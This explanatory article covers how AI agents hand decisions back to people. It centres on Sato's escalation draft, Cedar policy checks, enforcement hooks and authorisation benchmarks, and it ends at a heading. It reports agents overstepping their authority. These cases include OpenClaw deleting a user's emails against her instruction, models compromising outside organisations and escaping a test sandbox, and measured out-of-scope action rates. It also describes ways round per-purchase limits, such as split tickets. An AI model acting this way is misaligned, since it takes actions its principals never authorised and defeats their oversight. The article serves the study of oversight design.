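# When AI agents should hand a decision back to a person: insufficient authority, decisions reserved by policy, and the agent's own request for review

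## Background: delegated authority and the points where it runs out

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, such as booking a flight or moving a patient's appointment. It works on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, and under that principal's authority. The actions the principal allows make up the agent's authorised scope. A task may lead to a step that is outside this scope, that a rule reserves for a person, or that the agent doubts it can judge. Escalation means passing the decision about such a step to a person who has the authority to make it. Sato (2026), in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, argued that no existing standard specifies what must happen in these cases, and proposed a protocol that would.

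### What an agent consists of

The model at the centre of an agent only produces output, mostly text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that output into action. The harness gives the model descriptions of the available tools, which are ordinary software functions that, for example, query a database, make a payment or send a message. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured call containing the tool's name and arguments. The harness runs the call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step.

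In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe the system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which actions take effect, and U the user or institution that delegates authority. They separate these components because a change in one implies little about the others. For example, a model's strength does not determine whether it has authority to act or how broad its credentials are.

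The number of agent tools has grown quickly. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside software. The share of tools that change something, rather than look something up, rose over the period.

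### Delegation in ordinary language

The word "principal" comes from agency law. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the American Law Institute's definition of agency, under which one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and subject to their control, and the other consents. The definition fits software loosely, since it covers two persons who both assent. The agent's most basic duty still carries over to software, which is to stay within the scope the principal granted.

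The scope of delegated authority is harder to define for an AI agent than for older software. In a conventional business system, an administrator assigns each user a role with a list of permitted operations. An agent receives much of its authority through instructions in ordinary language. "Sort out my travel for Thursday" clearly covers looking up trains. Whether it also covers buying a ticket, or buying a non-refundable one, depends on information the instruction doesn't include.

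An agent may also receive authority from more than one party. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the human user from the operator, the organisation that configures the agent, supplies its credentials and sets its policies. A user can ask for something the operator prohibits, and an operator can install tools that a particular user has no right to use. When one agent hands part of a job to another, it should pass on narrower authority than it received, so that a person can still trace every action back to something a human delegated.

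### Being able to delete is not being allowed to delete

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent program named OpenClaw to her main email account. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 messages from her main account.

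The agent had the technical permission to delete, but deletion was outside its authorised scope because Yue had asked only for suggestions. Zhang and colleagues open with a milder, invented version of this case, in which the agent deletes only promotional mail and the user loses nothing she wanted. They still count it as a failure because the agent made a decision the user had kept for herself.

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, puts the distinction in set notation. Let P be the actions the platform permits and D the smaller set that the instructions assign to the agent. A violation is any action that changes something and is in P but not in D. For the mailbox, P contains reading, archiving and deleting, while D contains reading and making suggestions (which changes nothing), so archiving and deleting are violations.

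Kanchi argues that organisations cannot shrink P to match D at scale, because they grant permissions by role and revise them slowly, but hand out tasks one at a time and reassign them within hours. An account that builds and releases software can typically cancel any job in a project, even when the agent's task concerns a single release. *Sapien* (2026) is more optimistic. It describes a policy engine for agents in which a language model reads the request and the tool documentation before each task and writes a policy for that task alone. The software then applies the policy to every call. This adds a narrower filter without changing the account's underlying permissions. The filter is only as good as the model's reading of the request, and it is aimed at calls that clearly fall outside what the user intended, not at doubtful ones like the non-refundable ticket.

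Employers have long faced the same gap with their staff. Kanchi gives the example of an engineer whose access to live systems is broad enough to restart a service that belongs to another team. If nobody requested the restart, it counts as an incident, although the system accepted the command. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) says such people are usually restrained by professional judgement, supervision, approval procedures, and the prospect of losing a job or a reputation. Some of these restraints can be built into software. For example, a rule that two people must sign off a payment can become a rule that a second party must approve the agent's call. Fear of dismissal has no software equivalent, and Shajari warns that organisations cannot assume an agent will recognise an exceptional situation and hold back of its own accord, as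 a trusted employee might.

The evidence so far supports the warning. Zhang and colleagues built 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. In every task, an out-of-scope action was technically possible but not needed to finish the job. Agents took that action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

### From proposal to execution

If an agent cannot be relied on to stay in scope, a component outside it has to check its actions. This component, called an enforcement point, compares each proposed action with policy before the action runs. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes the usual form, a blocking hook. When the model requests a tool, the harness calls the hook and does not run the tool until the hook returns a decision. Because the hook sits in the platform's code, it can still block a harmful action that a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or email has led the model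 to request. By March 2026 several widely used agent products, including Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw, had such hooks in production.

Suppose a mailbox agent proposes to delete a message. The call goes to the enforcement point, which passes it to a policy engine along with its context. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the kinds of context that matter: what the principal delegated, whether the instruction came from the principal or from material the agent had retrieved, how much money is at stake, and whether anyone can reverse the action. The policy engine uses this context to evaluate the deletion itself. Traditional access control checks only whether a user may reach a resource, and the agent would pass that check because it is allowed to open the mailbox.

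*Agentao* (2026), a harness that developers can embed in their own software, labels the three possible answers allow, prompt and deny. "Allow" lets the deletion go ahead. "Deny" stops it, and some designs, including *Sapien*, return the refusal to the agent so that it can try another route. "Prompt" refers the decision to a person. The system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) pauses when it finds a sensitive tool in the code the agent has written, and resumes only after approval. An administrator can also make that approval automatic, in which case no person reviews the action.

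*Sapien* deliberately does not refer blocked calls to the user, arguing that referring every one would shift the work of enforcement onto the user. That is a fair objection to asking about everything, but it does not address out-of-scope actions that are useful and that the principal may well welcome. Refusing these automatically protects the principal's authority but gives the principal no chance to approve them.

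An enforcement point can apply only the rules it has. Yue stated her restriction in a message to the agent, so it held only as far as the model followed it. A rule at the hook requiring approval for every deletion would have held however the model interpreted her message, but someone would have had to write that rule, or a system like *Sapien* would have had to derive it.

An action may also run well after it was approved. In Shajari's example, a trading agent's order passes its check and waits in a queue. Before it goes out, new evidence about market conditions leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit. If the program at the end of the queue treats the order as already approved, it will execute the order on a lapsed authorisation. Shajari proposes a version number that increases whenever the agent's authority changes. If the order carries number 41 and the current number is 42, an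 enforcement point next to the exchange rejects it. An enforcement point may sit in the harness, in a gateway in front of the tools, or in the service that carries out the action, but a check made early in that chain cannot catch later changes.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person can oversee an agent in two ways. Human-in-the-loop means that a person approves an action before it happens. Human-on-the-loop means that the agent acts without asking while a person supervises and can intervene. Approval in advance takes time and attention for every action that needs it. Supervision takes less of both, but it is effective only if the person notices a problem in time and the mechanism for stopping the agent works.

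Yue's case contains both. She tried to put herself in the loop by telling the agent to wait for her word. When that failed, she was left on the loop, watching the deletions on her phone but unable to stop them from there. She had to run to the computer on which the agent was working. Her case illustrates Zhu and Cai's warning against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

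Sato's draft allows both positions. An organisation can name a condition to watch, such as a resource falling below a set level, and choose one of two settings for it. BLOCK pauses the agent's work until a person decides, while NOTIFY sends the person a message and lets the work continue.

### The Sato draft

Tom Sato, who works at MyAuberge K.K., posted the first version of the draft on 10 May 2026. The company's own hotel booking system is one of the draft's later examples. Sato writes that agents now take consequential actions in booking systems, healthcare coordination, financial operations and logistics, and he argues that people must be able to supervise them in this work.

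The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper posted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may write one, and the IETF gives such drafts "no formal status". Sato has marked his as intended for the standards track, but the IETF has not adopted it. The eighth and latest version, numbered -07 and dated 5 September 2026, makes only editorial changes. It expires on 5 March 2027 unless Sato replaces it.

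From the 29 May revision onwards, the draft opens with Sato's prediction that one of three failures follows when no protocol specifies what happens if an agent needs a human decision.

The agent may go beyond its authority and do things that no person approved, as OpenClaw did in Yue's mailbox.

An agent that reaches the limit of its authority may stall without telling anyone. For example, a logistics agent might need to pay a surcharge to keep a container on its ship, have no authority to spend the money, and stop. It would have broken no rule, but the dispatcher would learn of the problem only when the container missed the sailing.

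An agent may also keep running after its task has lost its purpose because the wider job has failed or someone has suspended or abandoned it. The May version calls this "ghost execution". For example, a booking agent might go on reserving hotel rooms for a cancelled conference. This differs from overstepping because each reservation may be within what the principal originally allowed. It is closer to Shajari's queued order, where the authority was real and then ended. Sato adds that in all three situations, the people responsible find out too late.

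These failures can happen without a protocol, but it is too strong to say that they must. Products such as *Agentao* already stop and ask a person, even though no common standard requires them to. However, each product does this in its own way, or not at all, and an organisation using several of them has no shared rule to hold them to.

Sato sorts the situations that call for a person into three cases. In scope insufficiency, the next action required is outside the agent's authorised scope. In policy-mandated oversight, a rule requires a person to decide, however capable the agent is. In agent-declared uncertainty, the agent judges that a person should decide before it continues.

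## The three kinds of case, and what they leave out

Sato's three cases are detected in different ways. In scope insufficiency, the policy engine checks the agent's proposed action against the permission rules and finds that the agent may not take it. In policy-mandated oversight, a rule identifies the action as a kind reserved for a person. In agent-declared uncertainty, detection depends on the agent's own judgement, so nobody learns of the problem unless the agent notices it and asks.

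In the first version of the draft, from May 2026, Sato also writes that an agent without authority for an action cannot determine whether a person would grant that authority. The draft calls asking for help when unsure "a first-class agent capability, not a failure mode", so the surrounding system should treat the request as normal operation.

The table gives one example of each case in the four fields Sato names. All twelve are illustrations, not real incidents.

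| Field | Scope insufficiency | Policy-mandated oversight | Agent-declared uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | The only seats left cost €340, and the agent may spend €250. | A travel manager must approve any trip to a country under a travel warning. | The traveller wants "the usual hotel", and the booking history shows two. |
| Healthcare coordination | The patient needs a scan at another hospital, and the agent may book only at its own. | A doctor must sign off every discharge, even a routine one. | Two records have the same name and birth date but different allergies. |
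| Finance | An invoice is in dollars, and the agent may pay only in euros. | A person must approve the first payment to any new supplier. | An email gives new bank details for a supplier, and the agent cannot tell whether it is genuine. |
| Logistics | The only carrier with space is not on the agent's list. | A safety officer must release every shipment of lithium batteries. | The tracking system shows a delivery that the customer says never came. |

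### Cases that overlap

An example can move from one column to another without any change in the facts. Sato writes his rules in Cedar, an access policy language whose normal results are permit and deny. He represents a reserved action as a forbidden one with a marker attached. The enforcement point must send marked denials to a person and ordinary denials back to the agent. If an employer adds the marker to the rule behind the €250 travel limit, the first example in the table becomes a case of policy-mandated oversight.

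Scope insufficiency can also depend on the agent's judgement. Sato defines scope as the set of actions the Cedar rules allow. This definition leaves out limits that a principal sets only in plain language, such as Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw to wait for her approval. Only the agent could have detected that limit, so from a designer's point of view her case belongs with agent-declared uncertainty.

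A refund can fall under two cases at once. Suppose a retailer's agent may issue refunds of up to €200, and company policy reserves every refund above €500 for a manager. If a customer asks for €800, the refund exceeds the agent's limit and is also reserved for a manager.

If the company treats this only as scope insufficiency, the request goes to whoever controls the agent's permissions, perhaps someone in IT. That person could raise the limit to €1,000, and the refund might go out without the manager seeing it. If the company treats it only as a reserved decision, the request reaches the manager but can still fail. Under the draft, the policy engine checks the action again after the manager approves it, and the approval doesn't override a denial for an unrelated reason. The €200 limit is such a reason, so the refund would still be denied.

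Sato deliberately separates these checks. The manager judges whether the refund is appropriate, while the policy engine checks whether the rules permit it. An approval should not implicitly change the rules.

The reservation should govern because it determines who decides, which no change to the agent's limit can do. The limit still applies, so either the manager can issue the refund from her own account, or the company can write the permission rule to let the agent exceed €200 when the request carries a manager's approval. Sato's own example of a reserved action similarly forbids an agent to finalise a booking without a human approval. A €300 refund would be simpler because it exceeds the agent's limit but no rule reserves it, so anyone entitled to widen the agent's authority may decide.

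The agent might also suspect that the €800 claim is fraudulent, in which case the third case, the agent's own request for review, would also apply. The draft then records policy routing as the reason for the pause, but the manager also receives a summary of the agent's goal, its stated confidence and the action it proposed.

When a rule stops an agent that has expressed no doubt, the enforcement point logs a discrepancy, and Sato recommends reviewing any agent that accumulates discrepancies. This makes sense for dangers the agent should have noticed, but less sense for reserved decisions. An agent may be confident, and correct, about the best date for a chemotherapy session and still have to wait for the oncologist. The log would count this as a discrepancy, even though the agent's confidence is no evidence of poor judgement.

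### The triggers in the Sato draft

In the May version, three triggers made the enforcement point pause the agent and send a request to a person: a rule routed the action to a person, the agent asked for review, or a monitored value crossed a threshold. These triggers do not correspond to the three cases. Insufficient scope has no trigger of its own in either the May or the September version. An out-of-scope action reaches a person only if somebody wrote a rule to send it there or the agent asks.

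A partial exception came after June. The enforcement point now also stops an agent that departs from its declared plan, and Sato counts some attempts at out-of-scope actions as departures. This does little for an agent that keeps to its plan but finds that it needs more authority.

Sato added triggers for invalid tasks and conflicting laws on 19 May, and by 10 June there were ten triggers. The person can normally approve the action, approve it with conditions, redirect the agent to a different action, end the session, or defer the decision to allow more time. Several triggers allow only some of these responses.

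| Trigger | When it fires | Answers open to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policy routing | A rule marks the proposed action as needing a person. | All five |
| 2. Agent's declaration | The agent marks its own proposed action as needing a person. | All five |
| 3. Threshold crossed | A monitored state, amount or pattern of events reaches a set point. | All five |
| 4. Task no longer valid | The wider task has failed, or someone has suspended or abandoned it. | End, defer, or redirect to clean-up work |
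| 5. Conflicting laws | No available action satisfies every jurisdiction that applies. | End, defer or redirect |
| 6. Absolute harm observed | The agent's data contain evidence of a harm that a companion draft prohibits outright. | End, or redirect to reporting it to an authority |
| 7. Legal violation observed | The agent's data contain evidence of illegal activity. | End or redirect; continued monitoring only if the evidence is weak |
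| 8. Budget shortfall foreseen | Before work starts, the estimated cost exceeds what is left. | Pay more, shorten the task, defer or cancel |
| 9. Budget running low | Spending reaches a warning level, by default 80%. | Pay more, stop at an agreed point, or defer the rest |
| 10. Budget exhausted | Nothing is left. | Pay more, end or defer |

All three of Sato's cases begin with a step the agent is about to take, but a threshold can trigger a review without one. Suppose the refund agent issues forty refunds of €190 in one afternoon. Each is within its limit and none needs a manager's approval, but together they come to €7,600, and the company might well want someone to review them. A threshold on the running total would trigger that review. This resembles policy-mandated oversight because a person is brought in under a rule. However, the enforcement point has to track the total, and Sato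 requires it to check thresholds after every logged event, not only when the agent asks to act.

A task that is no longer valid could count as scope insufficiency with nothing left in scope, but the person has a different question to answer. When a company cancels its conference, somebody has to decide how to close the work down, including what to do with the hotel rooms the agent has already reserved. Asking whether the agent may reserve one more room no longer makes sense. The draft therefore rules out approval and permits only clean-up actions.

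Conflicting laws fit the three cases badly. A principal cannot resolve the conflict by granting more authority, and the agent may be in no doubt that the laws conflict. In Sato's example, no single amendment to a contract can satisfy the consumer protection rules of two jurisdictions, yet the company's lawyer then redirects the agent to one that does. The contradiction is probably a drafting error, but it suggests a good reason to ask a lawyer. Software can report that something is impossible when it has only failed to find the answer.

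The triggers for observed harm differ even more from the original cases, because the agent may be doing nothing wrong. An agent reconciling payments might find a pattern that looks like money laundering in accounts it is entitled to read. The person has to decide what to do about the accounts, and a legal deadline for reporting may already be running. If someone asks the agent to help launder money, this trigger does not apply and the policy engine refuses the request. Sato grades evidence of illegal activity as suspicious, probable or evident. The agent may continue working when the grade is suspicious, but must stop when it is evident.

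Budget limits are closer to scope insufficiency, but they restrict how much the agent can use, not what kind of action it can take. They have three triggers because the person's remaining choices depend on when the trigger occurs. In Sato's example, a user asks the system to research a subject, write a report and email it to all her clients. The whole job needs 95,000 tokens, the units of text in which providers meter a model's work, but only 45,000 remain. The research alone would take 40,000. If the system warns the user before starting, she can choose to stop after the research with something complete. If it stops only when the budget is gone, she has the research and part of a report. The warning at 80% lets work continue to the next natural stopping point, whereas exhaustion stops it immediately.

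The triggers allow different answers, so it matters which one governs when several apply. The enforcement point checks them in numerical order and stops at the first that applies. Suppose company policy reserves a contract amendment for the legal department, and the amendment also falls under conflicting laws. Policy routing comes first, so the lawyer may approve the amendment, even though the draft does not allow approval when the conflict is the trigger. It would be safer to collect every trigger that applies and accept only the answers they all allow. The person would always have at least one answer available, because all ten triggers allow ending or cancelling the work.

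The September version added a situation that even the ten triggers had missed. When a hotel's agent tries to open a returning guest's preference profile and the guest's consent has expired, Sato sends the request to the guest, because neither the hotel, which is the agent's principal, nor any of its managers can consent for her. The original cases differ in what detects a limit, but here the important fact is that the authority belongs to somebody outside the organisation.

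### Two other classifications

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies situations in which an agent should refuse or ask a question before taking a consequential step. It includes 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail of the request, the tools or the data the agent will find. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair and hold back from the other.

Five of their eight scenarios are visible before the agent does anything:

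- The request omits something essential, as in "Send the patient's record" with no patient named.
- The request has several meanings. "Clean up my Gmail" could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe.
- The requirements contradict each other, such as a flight out of Paris on the day the user is due to travel there.
- The action has serious consequences the user may not have considered, such as posting their salary to a company-wide channel.
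- The tools cannot do the job, as when the user wants a Slack message and the agent has only email.

The other three emerge during the work:

- An essential tool keeps failing and nothing can replace it.
- The evidence conflicts. The user says the meeting is at 2 pm, and the calendar says 3 pm.
- A new risk appears. An agent clearing a temporary folder finds files labelled "CRITICAL – DO NOT DELETE".

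Almost all of the benchmark falls within Sato's third case, because the agent has to notice the problem itself. Liu and colleagues leave limits set by explicit policies, such as approval workflows and financial compliance rules, to future work, and they do not claim that their list is complete.

The eight scenarios also show that "uncertainty" is too narrow a name for the third case. An agent can be certain that two travel dates contradict each other or that it has no tool for Slack. A system that asks for help only when the agent's confidence falls below some level would miss both. The missing tool is not a lack of authority either. The user would gladly approve sending the message, but somebody would still have to install the tool or send the message by hand.

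Liu and colleagues found that the type of problem predicted how well agents did, but whether it appeared before or during execution did not. Timing still matters to designers because a check on the initial request can find a missing patient name but not a label on a file the agent hasn't opened yet. The system has to check again after each tool result, and by then the agent may already have deleted many of the files in the folder.

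*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) classifies reviews by what starts them. Its design is for applications with several agents and a written specification of what each may do. The specification can require a person's approval at a declared checkpoint. An agent can ask for review when it is unsure. The orchestrator, the component that coordinates the agents, can start a review when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting costs across the application.

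Declared checkpoints correspond to policy-mandated oversight, and agent requests correspond to agent-declared uncertainty. Reviews that the orchestrator starts cover cases like the forty refunds, which Sato handles with thresholds. Scope insufficiency is again absent from the list, since the system can simply block an out-of-scope call. However, Luo and Leon-Garcia's sample specification includes a procedure for requesting more authority. A research agent can ask for a tool that fetches web pages, but it must give a reason and a person must approve. This suits scope insufficiency better than Sato's arrangement does, because the manager's approval would change the limit that blocked the agent.

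In Sato's draft, an agent's request for help always pauses the work and goes to a person, while in Luo and Leon-Garcia's design the orchestrator decides whether to pass it on. This spares people trivial questions, but the orchestrator may itself be built on a language model, so one model can block another's request before any person sees it. Sato's rule is safer for irreversible actions.

### Distinctions that matter for design

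The most important distinction is whether anything outside the agent can detect the limit. A spending cap or a rule about lithium batteries works however badly the model reasons. But the conflict between the two patient records with different allergies may be found only if the agent notices it. If a designer can add an external check, such as an automatic search for duplicate records, the protection no longer depends on the model's judgement.

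Cases also differ in what the person has to supply. The €300 refund needs someone who can extend the agent's authority, while the €800 refund needs the manager's decision. "The usual hotel" needs a fact that only the traveller knows. Liu and colleagues describe a scheme by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian that comes close to sorting cases this way. It separates gaps in instructions, verification and authority, and its remedies are a clarifying question, a limited check or a handover. This scheme is more useful for deciding where to send a request than Sato's division, which can put the €300 and €800 refunds under the same heading.

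A designer also needs to know whether there is an action to approve. A screen with only "approve" and "reject" buttons works for a reserved payment, but not for a cancelled conference or a suspected money launderer, where the person needs to choose what happens next.

Some of the finer divisions differ in little more than name. In June, Sato illustrated policy routing with a chemotherapy appointment. The system paused, and the oncologist reviewed the laboratory results and approved the treatment within a set time window. In September, Sato used the same appointment, with the same oncologist giving the same answer, to illustrate a new class called high-stakes mandatory review. The new class differs mainly in that the oncologist must record her reasons and the hospital may not remove medical decisions from the high-stakes list, whereas it can rewrite an ordinary routing rule.

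## When the next step lies outside the agent's authority

Of Sato's three cases, insufficient scope seems the easiest to detect, because a program can compare a proposed action with a written limit. Deciding what should happen next is harder. Suppose an airline cancels a consultant's evening flight to Lisbon, where she has a meeting at nine the next morning. Her company's booking agent is allowed to spend up to €400 on rebooking her, but the only seats that would get her there in time cost €520.

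### Writing the limit down

A company usually records an agent's authority in several places. The agent's account has a role, such as "travel booker". When the agent calls another system, it presents an access token, a digital credential that specifies what the holder may do and when the permission expires. In Sato's draft, the token also limits the agent to one object, such as a particular consultant's booking, so the agent can't use it to change a colleague's booking.

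Roles and tokens tend to be coarse. They may establish that the agent can buy tickets without mentioning a price. A policy language can add the condition. In Cedar, the language Sato uses, the limit might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"booking",
  action == Action::"buyTicket",
  resource
) when { context.price <= 400 };
```

The enforcement point passes the proposed purchase and its price to Cedar, which checks for a rule that permits it. By default, Cedar denies any purchase that no rule permits, including €520 tickets, so nobody has to write a rule against them. A company can also write a "forbid" rule, which overrides every permit. Somebody who wants to make an exception can add a second, narrower permit if the purchase was denied by default, but not if a forbid rule applies, because the new permit would be overridden too.

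Sato (2026) argues in a companion draft, *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, that rules like these leave out the agent's purpose. If two agents request the same purchase for different reasons, the policy engine cannot tell them apart. Sato proposes that the agent submit a declaration of its goal, reasoning and confidence (from 0 to 1) with each action, and that policies be able to take the declaration into account. It would be unwise to let high confidence widen the agent's authority, because the agent reports that number itself and systematic errors take time to detect. The enforcement point logs a warning only once a pattern of mismatches appears between the agent's reported confidence and the outcomes of the same kind of action.

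### What the agent receives after a refusal

Web services commonly return status code 403 for a forbidden request. The booking agent can't tell from this code whether €520 is too much, its token has expired, or it may not buy from this airline at all, so it may try again. Sato therefore specifies a fuller refusal containing the reason, the alternative actions open to the agent, and a copy of the declaration it submitted. An agent that retries must explain what failed, what has changed since, and why it now expects to succeed.

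Developers can already build something similar. *Secure Agents*, a developer's blog post, describes the same six-clause Cedar policy in two agent frameworks, Pi and the Claude Agent SDK. According to the post, the framework can send the model the reason for a refusal, such as "this ticket exceeds the €400 limit", in place of the tool's response. The model then uses this reason to plan its next step. A precise reason helps the agent look for a cheaper flight or ask for the right amount, but it can also encourage less welcome responses because it gives the agent the exact number to stay under.

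### Four responses to a €520 fare

The agent could stop and tell the consultant that it has found nothing within its limit. This protects the company's money, but the last seats may sell while she works out what to do. If the agent stops without telling her, she may not discover the problem until it is too late to travel.

It could ask for €120 more. A useful request would include the €520 price of the only seats arriving in time, the agent's €400 limit, and how long the airline will hold the fare. "€120 more" could mean one ticket at €520 or a new limit for every future rebooking, so the agent should specify which it wants. This consultant's meeting is a reason only for the single ticket.

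A third possibility is a €380 seat that arrives at noon. Cedar permits the purchase, but the consultant would miss the meeting they were travelling for. If the €400 limit covers the whole trip and the ticket is non-refundable, buying the €520 seat afterwards would bring the total to €900, which is €500 over the limit instead of €120. A refundable ticket would be much better, since the agent could buy it and then ask about the earlier flight.

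Finally, the agent might find a route through Madrid on two separate tickets at €260 each. Cedar would permit both, because the rule above checks each purchase on its own. This is acceptable if the company meant €400 per ticket, but it seems much more likely to have meant €400 per rebooking. In that case, the agent has spent €120 without authorisation, and the log shows only two permitted purchases.

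The company could close this gap by setting the limit for the whole trip. Cedar evaluates each request from the information it receives, so the booking system would have to supply the running total. Even then, the rule would permit the first €260 ticket and refuse the second, leaving the consultant with only the ticket to Madrid. The check has to cover the whole itinerary before the agent buys any tickets.

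Asking is the best response unless a flight within the limit would also get the consultant to her meeting. It keeps the trip possible and leaves the decision about the extra €120 to someone with the authority to make it. But that person may not answer before the seats sell out, so the agent still needs a fallback, such as the refundable ticket.

### Approving the purchase is not granting the authority

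Suppose the agent asks, and the consultant's manager presses "approve". Her approval means she thinks the €520 ticket is worth buying, but it doesn't change the Cedar rule. As with the €800 refund, the policy engine in Sato's draft checks the purchase again after she approves it, and refuses because the price is still above €400. This second check stops a hurried manager from widening the agent's authority by pressing a button, but it also leaves the consultant without a ticket.

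Somebody therefore has to grant the authority as well. A travel administrator could add a permit for this one booking, up to €520, that expires at midnight. Raising the general limit would save time on the next cancellation, but would let the agent spend €520 on trips that nobody has considered. OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing access tokens, also lets software request broader access partway through a task. The manager could instead buy the ticket herself, as in the refund example, or the company could already have a rule permitting a ticket above €400 when a named manager has approved it. Sato's draft can support such a rule, because a manager can attach conditions to her approval, and the enforcement point passes them to Cedar for the second check. Her approval then also gives the agent the authority to buy the ticket, but only because whoever wrote the rule decided beforehand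 what her approval would permit. Without such a rule, her approval does not raise the €400 limit.

An approval should also cover only the purchase the manager saw. If the fare rises to €560 while she is deciding, the agent needs to ask again. The September revision requires anyone who relies on an approval as evidence for a specific action to check it against the original request.

### How a refused agent reaches a person under the Sato draft

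So far the example has assumed that the agent's question reaches the manager. But even the latest revision of Sato's draft has no trigger for an ordinary refusal, so the agent has to send the question by another route, and most of those routes work badly for the €520 ticket.

The simplest option is for the agent to ask for human review, which always pauses the work under Sato's draft. This works, but it means that handing back a decision for lack of authority depends on the agent's judgement, just as Sato's separate case of the agent requesting review does.

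The September revision also stops an agent that attempts an action missing from its list of available actions. A booking agent's list would presumably include "buy a ticket", because the agent may buy cheaper tickets, so this check would probably miss a purchase whose only problem is its price.

The enforcement point also prompts a person to confirm an action if the agent retries it more than three times. However, Sato defines this confirmation for actions that policy already permits, and the policy engine checks the action again afterwards. The booking agent would therefore have to keep retrying a refused purchase to reach a manager, and the manager's approval still would not let the purchase go through.

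An earlier revision of Sato's companion draft handles repetition more sensibly. The enforcement point counts earlier refusals of the same action from its own log rather than the agent's account, and a policy can send the action to a person after a set number of refusals. Sato recommends this limit but does not require it, so someone has to write it into the policy.

So Sato's draft only partly solves his first case. It reliably keeps the agent from buying the ticket, but a person may never hear about the refusal, and someone who does may be unable to grant the missing authority.

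### Limits that exist only in words

A program can check the €400 limit because it is a number. Many other limits exist only in a plain-language instruction, such as the earlier request to sort out Thursday's travel, and the agent has to infer what they are.

Zhang and colleagues identified 14 kinds of pressure that can lead an agent past such a limit. Five come from the principal's own instructions or settings. For example, an instruction may leave unclear where the task stops, or an old instruction may still seem to apply after circumstances have changed. The other nine come from the agent's surroundings. For example, the permitted route may take more steps than a shortcut, or someone without authority may make an extra action sound reasonable. Only two of the 14 involve an attacker.

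Even a reviewer with the full record may find it unclear where an agent's authority ends. In one task, a performer asks an agent to send her show dates to a concert booker. The agent sends the dates along with the venues, cities, ticket tiers and a short memo. A human reviewer decided that the agent had exceeded its authority, but the AI model that scored the runs marked it as staying within its authority. The verdicts differed over what "dates" covered, not over what the agent had sent.

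An agent may also treat access as evidence of authority. Kanchi cites a July 2026 disclosure by Anthropic that Claude models had compromised three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions had described the real systems as out of reach, but the models wrongly assumed that anything they could reach was a permitted target. Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

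### How often agents overstep

AuthorizationBench, which Zhang and colleagues released in October 2026, measures how agents behave when nothing external enforces the limits on their authority. As mentioned earlier, agents overstepped in 19.2% of its 6,864 runs. Each of its 286 tasks has an instruction, completion criteria, and a list of actions outside the agent's authority. In one task, the principal asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent finds the correct fix, but it also uses the principal's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

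The agent can consult a simulated principal during the task. The principal answers questions and refuses any out-of-scope action the agent proposes, but never says unprompted where the agent's authority ends.

Zhang and colleagues ran every task in 24 configurations, combining four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses. The rate of overstepping ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. The rate also varied by harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol overstepping in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

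Overall, more reasoning barely changed the rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 worsened from 16.2% to 19.6%. Developers therefore can't assume that more reasoning will make an agent notice its limits.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs under benign pressure and 17.6% of runs when the task contained malicious instructions. A separate comparison found no significant difference between out-of-scope actions that caused direct harm and those that didn't. Safety training may have taught these models to look for attackers but taught them little about which decisions belong to someone else, although the benchmark does not test the training itself.

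Zhang and colleagues go too far in inferring that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. They built the tasks from known failures and added pressures to overstep, whereas many everyday requests involve neither. However, they also limited each run to five minutes, and a longer job would give an agent more chances to overstep. Repeated use also adds risk. When they ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, agents overstepped at least once in 175 of the 720 combinations of task and configuration.

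### Whether asking first keeps agents in scope

Agents consulted the simulated principal before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They acted outside their authority in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and task type.

This is encouraging, but it does not prove that asking kept the agents in scope. An agent that handles a task cautiously may be more likely both to ask and to leave other people's files alone. Also, in 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both overstepped and asked the principal something, every question came after the first out-of-scope action, too late to prevent it. A booking agent would show the same pattern if it bought the €520 seat and then asked whether the consultant was happy with it.

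The simulated principal was also unusually dependable. It replied whenever the agent contacted it and was instructed to refuse every out-of-scope proposal, however persuasive. Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real principals before anyone treats the association as a causal benefit. A better test would use the same tasks and randomly assign whether the agent must ask before any doubtful action.

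Models also differed greatly in how often they consulted the principal before finishing. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%. Under Sato's draft, a person often learns of a refused action only if the model consults them.

### Why more capable models can overstep more

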